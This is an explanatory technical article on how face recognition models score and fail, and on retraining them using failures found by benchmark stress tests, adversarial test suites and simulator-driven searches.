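# Retraining face recognition models on the failures that stress tests find

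## How a face recognition model decides and how it fails

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from images of their faces. In verification, software compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport photo. In identification, software compares one image with a stored collection and returns the people it most resembles, if any. Phones, banks, airports and police forces use one or the other, and current systems for both use a neural network that turns a face into a list of numbers. The better networks are right more than 99% of the time on the usual test sets, but they still fail on faces that are turned away, half covered, badly lit or of a kind rare in their training images. One way to reduce these failures is to search for them and retrain the network on the images that cause them.

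### From photograph to score

da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a paper that argues for abolishing the technology, sets out the stages and how little each one keeps. A surveillance frame holds about two million pixel values. A detector finds the face in it and marks five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose, the corners of the mouth). Alignment software rotates and scales the face until the landmarks sit in standard positions, which leaves a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. The network converts that square into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Comparing two embeddings gives a single number, the similarity score, and a cutoff turns the score into yes or no.

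The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $x$ and $y$:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and less than 0 beyond that. In most uses, one of the two is a template, an embedding that the system stored when the person enrolled. The threshold is the cutoff score for a match, and it differs widely between systems. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for city camera surveillance, uses 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people in crowds, uses 0.72, although both use networks of the same family. Neither figure can be carried over to another system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics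 Leaderboard* (2025) that thresholds depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. It also warns that scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance of a match.

A face recognition system can fail before it computes a score. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added light random noise to photographs, and a commercial service from Tencent found no face in 48.9% of them. Retraining the embedding network can't fix these failures, because the detector never passes the face to it.

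### Two kinds of error, one threshold

A verification system can accept two different people as one, or reject two images of the same person. Suppose a tester has $N$ different-person pairs with scores $n_j$, and $M$ same-person pairs with scores $m_i$. NIST, in a report on a fingerprint matcher to which the same definitions apply, writes the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) at threshold $\tau$ as

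$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{n_j \ge \tau\}, \qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{m_i < \tau\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not. Both rates are just counts divided by totals.

This example uses invented scores for ten same-person and ten different-person pairs of photos. The same-person pairs score 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.31. The last pair scores lowest because one of its photos is a profile view. The different-person pairs score 0.46 (two sisters), 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 and −0.05.

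| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 removes three false matches but adds two false rejections. No threshold gets all twenty pairs right, because the profile view scores lower than the sisters do. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires changing the network so that it produces different scores, which is the basic reason to retrain it.

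Operators normally decide first how many false matches they can tolerate, then accept the false rejections that result. The tolerable number is small. For its demographic comparisons, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one false match per 33,000 different-person pairs. Measuring errors that rare takes a very large number of pairs. NIST's tests use over a billion different-person pairs and over a million same-person pairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* chose its threshold of 0.72 using 200 pairs, which is enough to detect gross errors but far too few to measure rare ones.

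The two errors also tend to have different causes. False non-matches often come from poor images or hidden features. According to NIST, false matches come mainly from faces that are alike, and they occur even in pristine photographs. So a repair aimed at blur or sunglasses may reduce false non-matches without reducing false matches between similar-looking people, such as sisters.

### Searching a gallery

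In identification, the system embeds the new image, called the probe, and compares it with every template in the stored collection, called the gallery. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a form in which the system then ranks the gallery by cosine similarity. A police investigator may look through the top of that list without a similarity threshold, but an automatic boarding gate needs one because nobody is there to check the match.

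Once a threshold is set, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed that verification is the special case of identification in which the gallery contains one person.

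Larger galleries are harder to search accurately because every extra template is another chance of a false match. If each comparison had an independent false match rate $f$, a search of $N$ templates would produce at least one false alarm with probability $1-(1-f)^N$. For $f$ of one in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000, this is about 9.5%. Real comparisons are not independent, and the make-up of the gallery matters as well as its size, but false alarms generally become more likely as the gallery grows. A network that makes very few errors at a passport gate, where it compares each face with one photo, can therefore raise frequent false alarms when it checks faces against a watch list.

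Some apparent recognition errors are actually labeling errors in the database. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother list two reasons why supposedly different people get high similarity scores: some are twins or siblings, and some are one person recorded under two identities. The second reason can account for most of the apparent errors. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) hand-checked the labels in MegaFace, a benchmark in which a model must rank the right person first among a million distractors. Their network scored 81.03% on the original labels and 98.35% on the corrected ones. Retraining on the network's apparent failures before that correction would have meant training mostly on labeling errors.

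### How training shapes the embedding

Engineers train the network as a classifier over a large, fixed set of people instead of writing rules about facial features. One of the training sets that Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 identities. The last layer of the network holds one vector per identity, which works roughly as the centre of that person's images. Training adjusts the network so that it places each image close to the centre for that person and far from the other centres.

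ArcFace, the method of that paper, scales all embeddings and centres to length one, so that only angles count. Let $\theta_j$ be the angle between an image and the centre of person $j$, and let $y_i$ be the correct person for image $i$. Over a batch of $B$ images the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + \sum_{j \ne y_i} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}, \qquad z_i = s\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)$$

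Here $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right person, and $z_i$ is that person's score with the margin $m$ included. The constant $s$, set to 64, controls how sharply that probability changes with differences in angle. The margin $m$, set to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), makes the task harder by adding to the angle between each image and its own centre.

In an example with two people, an image lies 50 degrees from its own person's centre and 70 degrees from the other's. Without the margin, the classifier is already right and the loss is below a hundred-millionth, so training has almost nothing to correct. With the margin, the 50 degrees count as about 79, so the other centre appears nearer and the loss rises to about 9.3. Training then keeps pulling the image toward its own centre until it is closer to that centre than to the other by more than the margin. As a result,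 images of the same person end up close together, with gaps between different people.

Deng and colleagues trained one network design on the same half a million images with different losses. Adding the margin raised accuracy from 98.56% to 99.53% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of news photographs that has long been the field's standard test. On a set that pairs frontal with profile views, it raised accuracy from 89.79% to 95.56%. The comparison somewhat overstates the margin's benefit, since an ordinary classifier without the scaling to length one reached 94.39% on the profile set.

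After training, engineers discard the classification layer and keep the part that produces embeddings. That part has to work on people who weren't in the training data, so Deng and colleagues removed from that data everyone who also appeared in the tests. Detectors and losses have improved since, but da Hora finds the overall architecture remarkably stable, and ArcFace is still in ordinary use in 2026.

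The formula has no term for pose, light or sunglasses. The network learns to ignore a kind of variation only to the extent that each person's training images contain it. If very few people in the training set appear in profile, the loss can become very small while the network still maps profile views to the wrong place.

### Fragility, and why a good average hides it

A model is fragile to a change if the change greatly raises its error but a human observer can still recognise the person. The noise that Kang and colleagues added is a clear example, since people could still easily tell who was in the pictures. The definition includes a human observer because some images no longer contain enough information to identify anyone. Nobody could reliably identify a person from a grainy shot of a hooded, half-hidden face, like the one that led to a wrongful arrest in the United States.

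A drop in accuracy is a reason to look at the pairs of photos a model got wrong, because only the pairs that people can still match count towards fragility. CPLFW, a harder version of the LFW benchmark, uses the same people with larger differences in pose. In a table from Deng and colleagues, the ArcFace network's accuracy fell from 99.82% on LFW to 92.08% on CPLFW, so its error rate grew about 44-fold. The accuracy of individual human judges also fell, from 97.27% to 81.21%, so part of the network's loss must come from pairs that are hard for everybody.

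Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose and age widen the angles between images of one person, so the best threshold for such pairs is looser. A deployed system generally has a single fixed threshold, so it will reject some turned faces that a threshold chosen for turned faces would have accepted.

Average accuracy hides these failures. Suppose 1% of a test set shows profile views, and a model gets 30% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 99.5%. LFW has 6,000 pairs, so a score of 99.8% means about twelve mistakes, too few to reveal any pattern. The 19 models and three commercial services that Kang and colleagues examined all scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on LFW. They note that most benchmarks concentrate on similarly ideal conditions.

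Error rates vary with the type of photo. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, by the vendor Neurotechnology, summarises NIST's results as of October 19, 2026, with one algorithm per developer. At a false match rate of 0.001%, the median algorithm rejected 0.44% of same-person pairs of police mugshots and 13.17% of same-person pairs that matched a border-crossing photo with one from an unattended kiosk. The best results were 0.20% and 3.34%, respectively. Kiosk photos differ from mugshots in several ways (many show the face tilted downwards, and some crop it), so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

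A cleaner comparison uses only visa and border photos, at a false match rate of 0.0001%. The median rejection rate was 0.78% over all pairs and 3.85% over pairs whose head angles differed by 45 degrees or more. The best rates were 0.14% and 0.24%, respectively. Some developers have evidently nearly solved the problem of large head turns, while many have not, which is decent evidence that this sort of failure can be repaired.

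### The repair cycle

The repair begins with a stress test, in which engineers vary the conditions, or search for bad ones, to find where the model fails. Each wrong answer is a failure case, and a describable condition under which such cases cluster, such as sunglasses or profile views, is a failure mode. The engineers choose which failures to train on, leaving out wrong labels and faces that nobody could recognise, and then collect or generate images that show the chosen conditions. They use these images for targeted retraining, often by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the existing model instead of starting again. Targeted retraining always risks forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. A held-out test, on people and images not used in the earlier steps, shows whether the repair carries over to new people and images. If it does, the new model can go into service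 with a newly set threshold. Few studies follow one face model through all these steps. *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (Suri, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), for instance, covers the middle steps. It uses feedback from several recognition models to generate faces that are harder by a controlled amount, then trains a network on 20 real and 20 generated images for each of 10,575 people.

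## Stress tests that apply a fixed list of changes to faces

The most direct way to find a model's failures is to list conditions that might cause them, test the model under each one and record the error rates. The conditions with the highest error rates show where the model may need repair. Because the list is fixed, engineers can repeat the test after retraining and compare the results.

### Kinds of stress test

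D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe three kinds of stress test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A stratified test divides an existing test set by some feature and compares the scores of the parts. NIST's separate error rate for pairs whose head angles differ by 45 degrees or more is an example. Stratified tests are easy to run, but the parts may differ in other ways (profile photos might also be darker). A shifted test uses images from a different distribution, such as pictures with added noise or from another camera, and measures how much the change worsens performance on average. A contrastive test compares a model's output on an image with its output on an altered copy. If the copy differs in only one respect, that difference must explain any change in the output. Counterfactual pairs in face recognition can be used in contrastive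 tests.

The results of any stress test describe one trained network and may not hold for another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to classify photographs of objects, using the same data and code and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

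They also fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from one starting point. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. The spread may be different for face networks, but a gain of a point or two on one condition after fine-tuning could be luck. Engineers can only find out by repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds.

### OODFace: thirty changes at five strengths

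OODFace, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, is a shifted test. It applies 20 kinds of image damage (corruptions) and 10 changes of appearance to three public sets of faces. Each of these 30 alterations comes in five strengths, which makes 150 altered versions of each set. The corruptions use simple formulas to imitate bad light and weather, sensor faults, movement, processing errors and objects in front of the face. The occlusion test, for example, covers between 5% and 25% of the picture with random ellipses. The appearance changes, such as ageing, a closed mouth, a turned head or makeup, mostly require generative image editors.

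Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be a model's accuracy on the unaltered images and $A_{c,s}$ its accuracy under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The relative corruption error is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

$$\mathrm{RCE}_{c,s} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The score for a whole model replaces $A_{c,s}$ with the average accuracy over all corruptions and strengths. For TopoFR, a network from 2024, accuracy on LFW fell from 99.78% to an average of 82.18% under Gaussian noise, which randomly alters every pixel. This is a relative error of 17.6%. The measure understates the damage because half of the LFW pairs show the same person, so guessing would already score 50%. TopoFR's share of wrong answers rose 81-fold, from 0.22% to 17.82%.

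Kang and colleagues tested 19 open models this way. The table shows the LFW accuracy of four of them, in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

| Condition | FaceNet (2015) | ArcFace (2019) | AdaFace (2022) | TopoFR (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.23 | 99.50 | 99.83 | 99.78 |
| Brightness | 98.20 | 99.05 | 99.73 | 99.50 |
| Random occlusion | 93.74 | 94.58 | 98.43 | 98.10 |
| Defocus blur | 94.30 | 88.31 | 87.34 | 85.53 |
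| Gaussian noise | 87.84 | 93.21 | 87.68 | 82.18 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.74 | 88.90 | 87.13 | 70.70 |
| All 20 corruptions | 92.51 | 95.16 | 95.20 | 92.49 |

Noise did the most harm, and high accuracy on clean images gave little protection. TopoFR was nearly the best of the 19 models on unaltered photos, but across all the corruptions it did no better than FaceNet, which is nine years older. FaceNet also handled defocus blur better than any other model tested. A team therefore can't rely on a general list of weak conditions and has to test its own model.

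The results for individual changes are more useful than the group averages. Kang and colleagues call the effect of sensor faults negligible for most models, but defocus blur, which is in that group, lowered most of the models to between 80% and 89%. AdaFace stayed above 99.7% under colour shifts and pixelation, which are in the same group.

Some of the failures may not show fragility, because a model is fragile only if it fails on faces that people can still recognise. Kang and colleagues give the density of their salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, as 0.01% to 0.5%. A density of 0.01% would change only a few pixels in a small face image, yet one commercial service failed on every image at every density. The figures are probably fractions mislabelled as percentages, in which case the highest density changes half the pixels.

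The changes of appearance seem to have had only mild effects, with relative errors of at most about 4%, but the results are hard to interpret. Eight of the ten changes rely on generative editing of the whole face, and AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on all eight. Turning the head apparently lowered its score no more than opening the eyes did. That is hard to reconcile with NIST's results on real photographs, where large head turns increased the median algorithm's rejections about fivefold. Other software added the remaining two changes, makeup and glasses with a fringe, and AdaFace scored above 99% on both. My best explanation is that the editor itself lowers the scores, because it redraws the face and makes it slightly less like the person whatever the requested change.

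Kang and colleagues also tested three commercial services, which often returned no result at all. Tencent's failure to find a face in 48.9% of noisy images was the mildest case: under the same Gaussian noise the share was 71.8% for iFLYTEK's service and 90.0% for Aliyun's. Although Kang and colleagues introduce the Tencent figure as a result for light noise, it matches the entry in their full results, so it appears to be an average that includes the heavy noise as well. Tencent's service was right on 95.9% of the samples it accepted. Counting the rejected ones as failures leaves 49.1%:

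$$(1 - 0.4887) \times 95.94\% \approx 49.05\%$$

The 49.1% can't be compared with the open models' scores. Kang and colleagues cropped and aligned the LFW faces before damaging the images, so the open models never had to find a face in a noisy picture. A developer planning a repair needs separate figures for detection and recognition.

OODFace covers only the testing step of the repair cycle. Kang and colleagues tried restoring the images before recognition, which helped with noise but worsened results under some other conditions. They suggest training on similarly altered images but leave that to future work.

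### CounterFace: one attribute at a time

Real counterfactual pairs are very hard to collect. For example, each person would have to pose with and without a beard in the same light and with the same expression. *Counterface* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial pairs instead. Image editors often change more than the user requests, such as adding a smile when asked only for glasses. Ramesh and colleagues therefore generated far more pairs than they needed and kept those that passed a set of automatic checks (rejection sampling).

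The researchers started with 150 celebrity names for each of eight demographic groups: East Asian, Indian, Black and White men and women. Names gave more varied and consistent faces than bare demographic descriptions. An image generator produced six portraits per name, or 900 per group, and two of the researchers removed names whose portraits did not look like one person. Two editing programs then added or removed each of 20 attributes, such as sunglasses, a goatee or blond hair, producing 144,000 candidate pairs.

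Each candidate had to meet three requirements. Validity means that the edited face looks natural and still shows the same person. Correctness means that the intended attribute changed, and specificity means that no other listed attribute did. If $a_i(x)$ is 1 when face $x$ has attribute $i$ and 0 when it does not, and $x'$ is the edited face, the last two requirements are

$$a_i(x') = 1 - a_i(x), \qquad a_j(x') = a_j(x) \ \text{ for all } j \ne i$$

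with exceptions for attributes that naturally go together. Separate detectors searched for distortions. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, judged the attributes. For each combination of attribute and group, Ramesh and colleagues picked whichever of three such models agreed best with human judgements on ten sample faces.

Of the 26,733 pairs that passed the distortion and correctness checks, 11,821 also passed the specificity check and make up the dataset. The target was 75 pairs for each of the 160 combinations, and 153 combinations reached it.

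To keep both faces in a pair looking like the same person, Ramesh and colleagues tuned the editors by hand. They then surveyed people, with about three respondents per pair. In 95.0% of 1,583 pairs, a mix of accepted and rejected ones, a majority saw the same person. No software made this check. A face recognition model could have, but it would have thrown out the pairs it could not match, which are the failures the test should find.

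In the paper's survey, a majority of respondents agreed with the software about attributes on only 63% of accepted pairs. At least one respondent agreed on 84%, which University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Keep the beard* (2026), an article about the project, reports as the share of cases in which the images showed the right change. A failure rate of a few percent for some combination could therefore come from faulty pairs, and even high rates need checking where the edit is drastic, as with a thick beard on a woman's face.

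Ramesh and colleagues ran the pairs through two commercial services, AWS Rekognition and Face++, and four open models, AdaFace, MagFace, ArcFace and FaceNet. They set each system's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1%, about 33 times the rate NIST uses in its demographic comparisons. The table gives false non-match rates, in percent, for some of the combinations.

| Change and group | AWS | AdaFace | MagFace | FaceNet |
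|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, East Asian men | 24.0 | 39.2 | 46.7 | 76.0 |
| Sunglasses, Black men | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 27.0 |
| Face mask, East Asian women | 18.7 | 52.8 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Face mask, Black men | 0.0 | 4.1 | 12.0 | 30.7 |
| Thick beard, East Asian men | 24.0 | 32.4 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Thick beard, White men | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| Shoulder-length hair, East Asian men | 28.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
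| Baldness, Indian women | 4.0 | 2.7 | 33.3 | 76.0 |
| Scarf, East Asian women | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Sunglasses and face masks caused trouble for all six systems, as did thick beards on East Asian men. Changes at the edge of the face, such as scarves and headbands, had little effect on any system except ArcFace. Other failures were specific to one or two systems. Baldness in Indian women was a serious problem for MagFace and a minor one for AdaFace, although the two networks have the same design and training data and differ mainly in the loss function. With at most 75 pairs per combination, differences of a few points can be chance, but a gap of 30 points is much less likely to be.

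Ramesh and colleagues report that AdaFace rejected 1.4% of the sunglasses pairs for Black men, 2.7% for Indian men and 9.3% for White men. These figures don't support their statement that systems other than AWS fail on sunglasses "almost always", which the university's article repeats in stronger terms. A developer who relied on that statement could add training images for groups that barely need them.

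Some evidence suggests that the training data matters. A version of AdaFace trained on another collection of web photos rejected 29.7% of the sunglasses pairs for East Asian men, down from 39.2%, and 6.7% for Indian women, down from 16.0%. Results for thick beards were similar in both versions. The improvement on sunglasses suggests that retraining could repair some failures, but the comparison used only one training run of each version, so the random seed may have affected the results.

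CounterFace measures only false non-matches, since both images in each pair are meant to show the same person. Its thresholds come from unedited faces. So if retraining made a network more likely to match people in sunglasses with strangers, its CounterFace score could improve while its false matches increased. Anyone who uses the dataset to guide retraining also needs pairs of different people under the same conditions.

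Ramesh told the university that companies can use the results to "retrain or improve the system for those failing modes". They will need other images for retraining, because the dataset's licence prohibits training on it. That restriction also usefully keeps the test images out of the training set.

### RobFace: attacks computed in advance

OODFace and CounterFace apply changes without regard to how a particular model works, whereas an adversarial attack searches for a change that makes a particular model give the wrong answer. The standard method, projected gradient descent, calculates how each adjustable part of the image affects the model's output and alters the image step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. This gives an estimate of worst-case robustness, the share of pairs for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. The search is slow, requires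 access to the model's internals and must be repeated for every new model.

Changes that fool one model often fool others. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, used this to build RobFace, a reusable suite of precomputed altered faces. For the glasses test, they took 6,000 pairs of photos and drew synthetic glasses on one face in each pair, covering at most 5% of the image. They made about 100 versions per pair, and each new version had to push one chosen network's score further towards the wrong answer. This produced about 600,000 candidates, from harmless to very damaging. They then used an optimisation program to pick 2,334 of them, so that the scores of five tuning networks on this set followed the results of attacking each network individually.

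The full suite has 26,336 samples. It covers glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age, pose and two kinds of small pixel change. The tester runs a system on the samples and measures the share it still gets right. The test needs no access to the system's internals, so it also works on commercial services.

Across nine networks, the correlation between RobFace scores and the results of individual attacks ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting. Five of the nine were used to tune the suite, so only the other four provide independent evidence. The selection of images clearly matters, because the correlation fell to 0.19 when Zhang and Sun used randomly sampled glasses instead of their generated ones.

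RobFace is reported to be more than 200 times faster than the attacks. The averages listed for the nine networks are about 96 minutes per type of change for the attacks and 40 seconds for RobFace, which is closer to 140 times faster. The speedup ranged from about 50-fold to over 400-fold across networks. Building the suite took nearly ten hours of computing per type of change, on top of the attacks on the tuning networks, so it is worthwhile for a team that tests many models or many retrained versions of one model.

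RobFace scores measure performance on images built to be difficult, so they don't show how often systems fail in daily use. One network scored zero on the glasses test, even though the newer systems in CounterFace handled ordinary glasses well.

Zhang and Sun also fine-tuned that network directly on the public suite, which raised its glasses score from 0 to 0.98. On a second suite, selected with a different random seed, it scored 0.52. Much of the apparent improvement came from fitting the particular test images, but a good part of it carried over. Even the 0.52 may overstate the improvement, because they selected the second suite with the same method and the same kinds of change. Repairs based on a fixed list therefore still need a held-out test.

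### Combinations and unlisted conditions

These suites mostly test one change at a time, while real photographs often combine several. Suppose a pair of images of the same person scores 0.70 and the threshold is 0.50. If sunglasses lower the score by 0.12 and a turned head lowers it by 0.15, the pair passes each test separately. If the effects add up, a turned head with sunglasses scores 0.43 and the system rejects the pair, a failure that the separate tests would miss.

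These numbers are invented, but CounterFace offers some evidence that extra changes matter. Ramesh and colleagues also built a version without the specificity check, in which an edited face could differ from the original in several ways. False non-match rates rose for most combinations in all six systems, most of all for facial hair and items that cover the face. The specificity check makes it easier to tell which attribute caused a failure, but it also removes many of the harder cases that would occur in deployment.

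Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. OODFace's 30 changes at five strengths give 150 conditions. Combining two changes at a time gives 10,875 conditions, and combining three gives 507,500. Some of these make no sense, such as a face that is both older and younger, but most are possible.

A fixed list also can't test for a condition that nobody put on it. OODFace has no test for facial hair, so it could not have exposed the problem with thick beards on East Asian men. CounterFace has no tests for blur, noise or head pose, and no Middle Eastern or Hispanic groups. It also records only whether an attribute is present, so a light beard and a heavy one count the same. A longer list would fill some of these gaps, but somebody would still have to think of each condition first. Software can instead search through many settings at once, which is practical when a simulator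 generates the faces.

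## Searching a face simulator for failures

A face simulator is a program that draws a face from numerical settings, such as the width and angle of the head. Search software can vary all the settings together and use each recognition score to choose what to try next, so it can reach combinations that nobody listed in advance. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) developed such a search for face verification in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*. They tested networks but did not retrain any on the failures they found.

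### The simulator's controls

Ruiz and colleagues used FLAME, a 3D head model based on 3,800 scans. FLAME treats any head as an average head $\bar{h}$ plus a weighted mix of typical deviations $d_i$:

$$h = \bar{h} + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The weights $a_i$ are the shape settings. The first two roughly control the height and width of the face, and raising the fourth tucks in the jaw. A second model sets the texture, which is the skin colour and surface detail, in much the same way. Other controls move the jaw, neck and eyes, change the expression, turn the head, and place the camera and the lights.

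The simulator defines each person by a fixed set of shape and texture settings. Drawing the same person once from the front and once turned gives two images that are certain to show the same person. This avoids the labeling errors that account for many apparent failures in photo databases.

Ruiz and colleagues varied shape, texture and head angle in their searches, but not lighting, which the simulator could also vary. The simulator has no controls for adding a hairstyle, a thick beard or sunglasses, so the searches could not have found the sunglasses failures that Ramesh and colleagues reported.

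Each shape and texture setting had to stay within two standard deviations of the average, but this rule did not restrict how many settings could be extreme at once. A face with most of its 60 settings near their limits would be far stranger than a face with only one near its limit.

### What the search tries to maximise

Let $\rho$ stand for the full list of settings, $C$ for the permitted settings, and $q(x,y\mid\rho)$ for the images $x$ and correct labels $y$ that the simulator produces from them. Let $L(f(x),y)$ be the loss of the network $f$, which is higher for worse answers. Testing on random faces estimates the average loss over all settings. The search looks for the settings with the worst expected loss:

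$$\max_{\rho \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q(x,y\mid\rho)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

Finding the true maximum would take far too long, so the search stops at the first settings that produce a wrong answer. For a same-person pair, that means a similarity score $S(\rho)$ below the threshold, which was 0.298 for the main network. The reward that guides the search should therefore rise as the score falls:

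$$R(\rho) = -S(\rho)$$

Ruiz and colleagues describe their reward as the "negative loss". Taken literally, that would steer the search towards easy faces, but their results show that the software steered it towards hard ones.

Both images in each pair showed the same person, so the study measured only false non-matches. A search for false matches would pair images of two different people and reward high similarity scores.

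### Policy gradients step by step

Ruiz and colleagues used a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that needs only the settings and the resulting score. If every step from settings to score were differentiable, they could have calculated directly how each setting affects the score, but they assumed that a simulator generally does not allow this.

The policy is a probability distribution from which the software draws settings. Here it is a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ that the search adjusts and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.05 for each setting. One iteration runs as follows:

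1. The software draws $K$ lists of settings from the policy.
2. The simulator draws a pair of images for each list.
3. The recognition network computes a similarity score for each pair.
4. If any score is below the threshold, the search stops and saves those settings.
5. Otherwise the software computes the rewards, subtracts a baseline $b$ (such as their average), and moves the mean towards the draws that did better than the baseline.

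For a normal distribution, the estimated direction of improvement is

$$g = \frac{1}{K\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\rho_k-\mu)\,\big(R(\rho_k)-b\big)$$

In this invented example, head angle is the only setting, with 0 for frontal and 1 for a full profile. The mean is 0.40, and the four draws are 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. Their similarity scores are 0.62, 0.58, 0.46 and 0.38, so the average reward is −0.51. The rewards for the two larger angles are above this average, and those for the two smaller angles are below it. The formula gives $g = 0.30$. With a step size of 0.1, the mean moves from 0.40 to 0.43, and the next draws will show heads turned slightly more. With 62 settings the calculation is the same, except that $\mu$ and $g$ are lists of 62 numbers.

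Some newer simulators make policy gradients unnecessary. *AEGIS* (2025), a method for hiding the identity of 3D avatars, uses a FLAME-driven head and a differentiable renderer, so it can compute exact gradients of the recognition score with respect to the avatar. Policy gradients are still useful when the recognition system is a commercial service that returns only a score.

Bayesian optimisation is another way to search without gradients. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to predict the loss at untested settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and then tests the most promising setting. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) describes such a search over six settings of a simulated head, run on four commercial face detectors. After 800 samples it had found 724 missed faces, compared with 503 for random sampling. The detectors missed darker-skinned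 faces more often. However, the head could turn as far as 145 degrees from the camera, so some of the missed faces must have been largely out of view.

### How many failures the search found

The first experiment used an ArcFace network that scored 99.1% on LFW. Each pair of images showed a simulated person from the front and in profile, and the search varied 15 shape and 15 texture settings. The network matched 99 of 100 random people correctly. Ruiz and colleagues then ran 100 searches of up to 200 iterations each and reported an accuracy of 36%.

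That 36% is the share of searches that ended without finding a failure, so it can't be read as an accuracy over faces. The comparison also favours the search, which had up to 200 iterations to find a failure while each random person had one chance. If 1% of random faces fail, then 200 random draws would include at least one failure with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

which is more than the 64% of searches that succeeded. The 1% rests on a single failure and could easily be several times too high or too low, but the drop from 99% to 36% doesn't by itself show that the search beats luck.

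The second, more informative experiment covered four networks and 62 settings: 30 for shape, 30 for texture, and two for turning and tilting the head. Ruiz and colleagues compared the search with three simpler methods. Uniform sampling draws every permitted value with equal probability. Wide Gaussian sampling draws from a broad bell curve. Random optimisation takes small random steps and keeps the ones that help. The table shows their accuracies converted into numbers of failures.

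| Network | Uniform sampling, failures in 1,000 faces | Wide Gaussian sampling, failures in 1,000 faces | Random optimisation, successes in 100 runs | Policy gradient, successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 |

The policy gradient clearly beat random optimisation on all four networks, which is the best evidence that following the gradient helps. For the first network, the 100 searches took 12,587 iterations and found 51 failures. The 49 unsuccessful searches would have used 9,800 iterations, or 200 each, so a successful search took about 55 on average.

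Ruiz and colleagues compare the search's 51 failures in 12,587 iterations with one failure in 1,000 uniform samples. The search's failure rate is about four times as high, although a single failure is a weak basis for a ratio. They also give no value for $K$, so an iteration may have used several images.

Wide Gaussian sampling did better than either on this measure, with seven failures in 1,000. For the third network it found 23, or 2.3%. The search's rate there must have been below 1%, because its 34 unsuccessful runs alone would have taken 6,800 iterations. The Gaussian was so wide that about a third of the values drawn for each setting would fall outside the permitted range unless the software cut them off, so the sampled faces may simply have been more extreme. Broad random sampling is still worth trying first, since it is much simpler and every draw can run in parallel.

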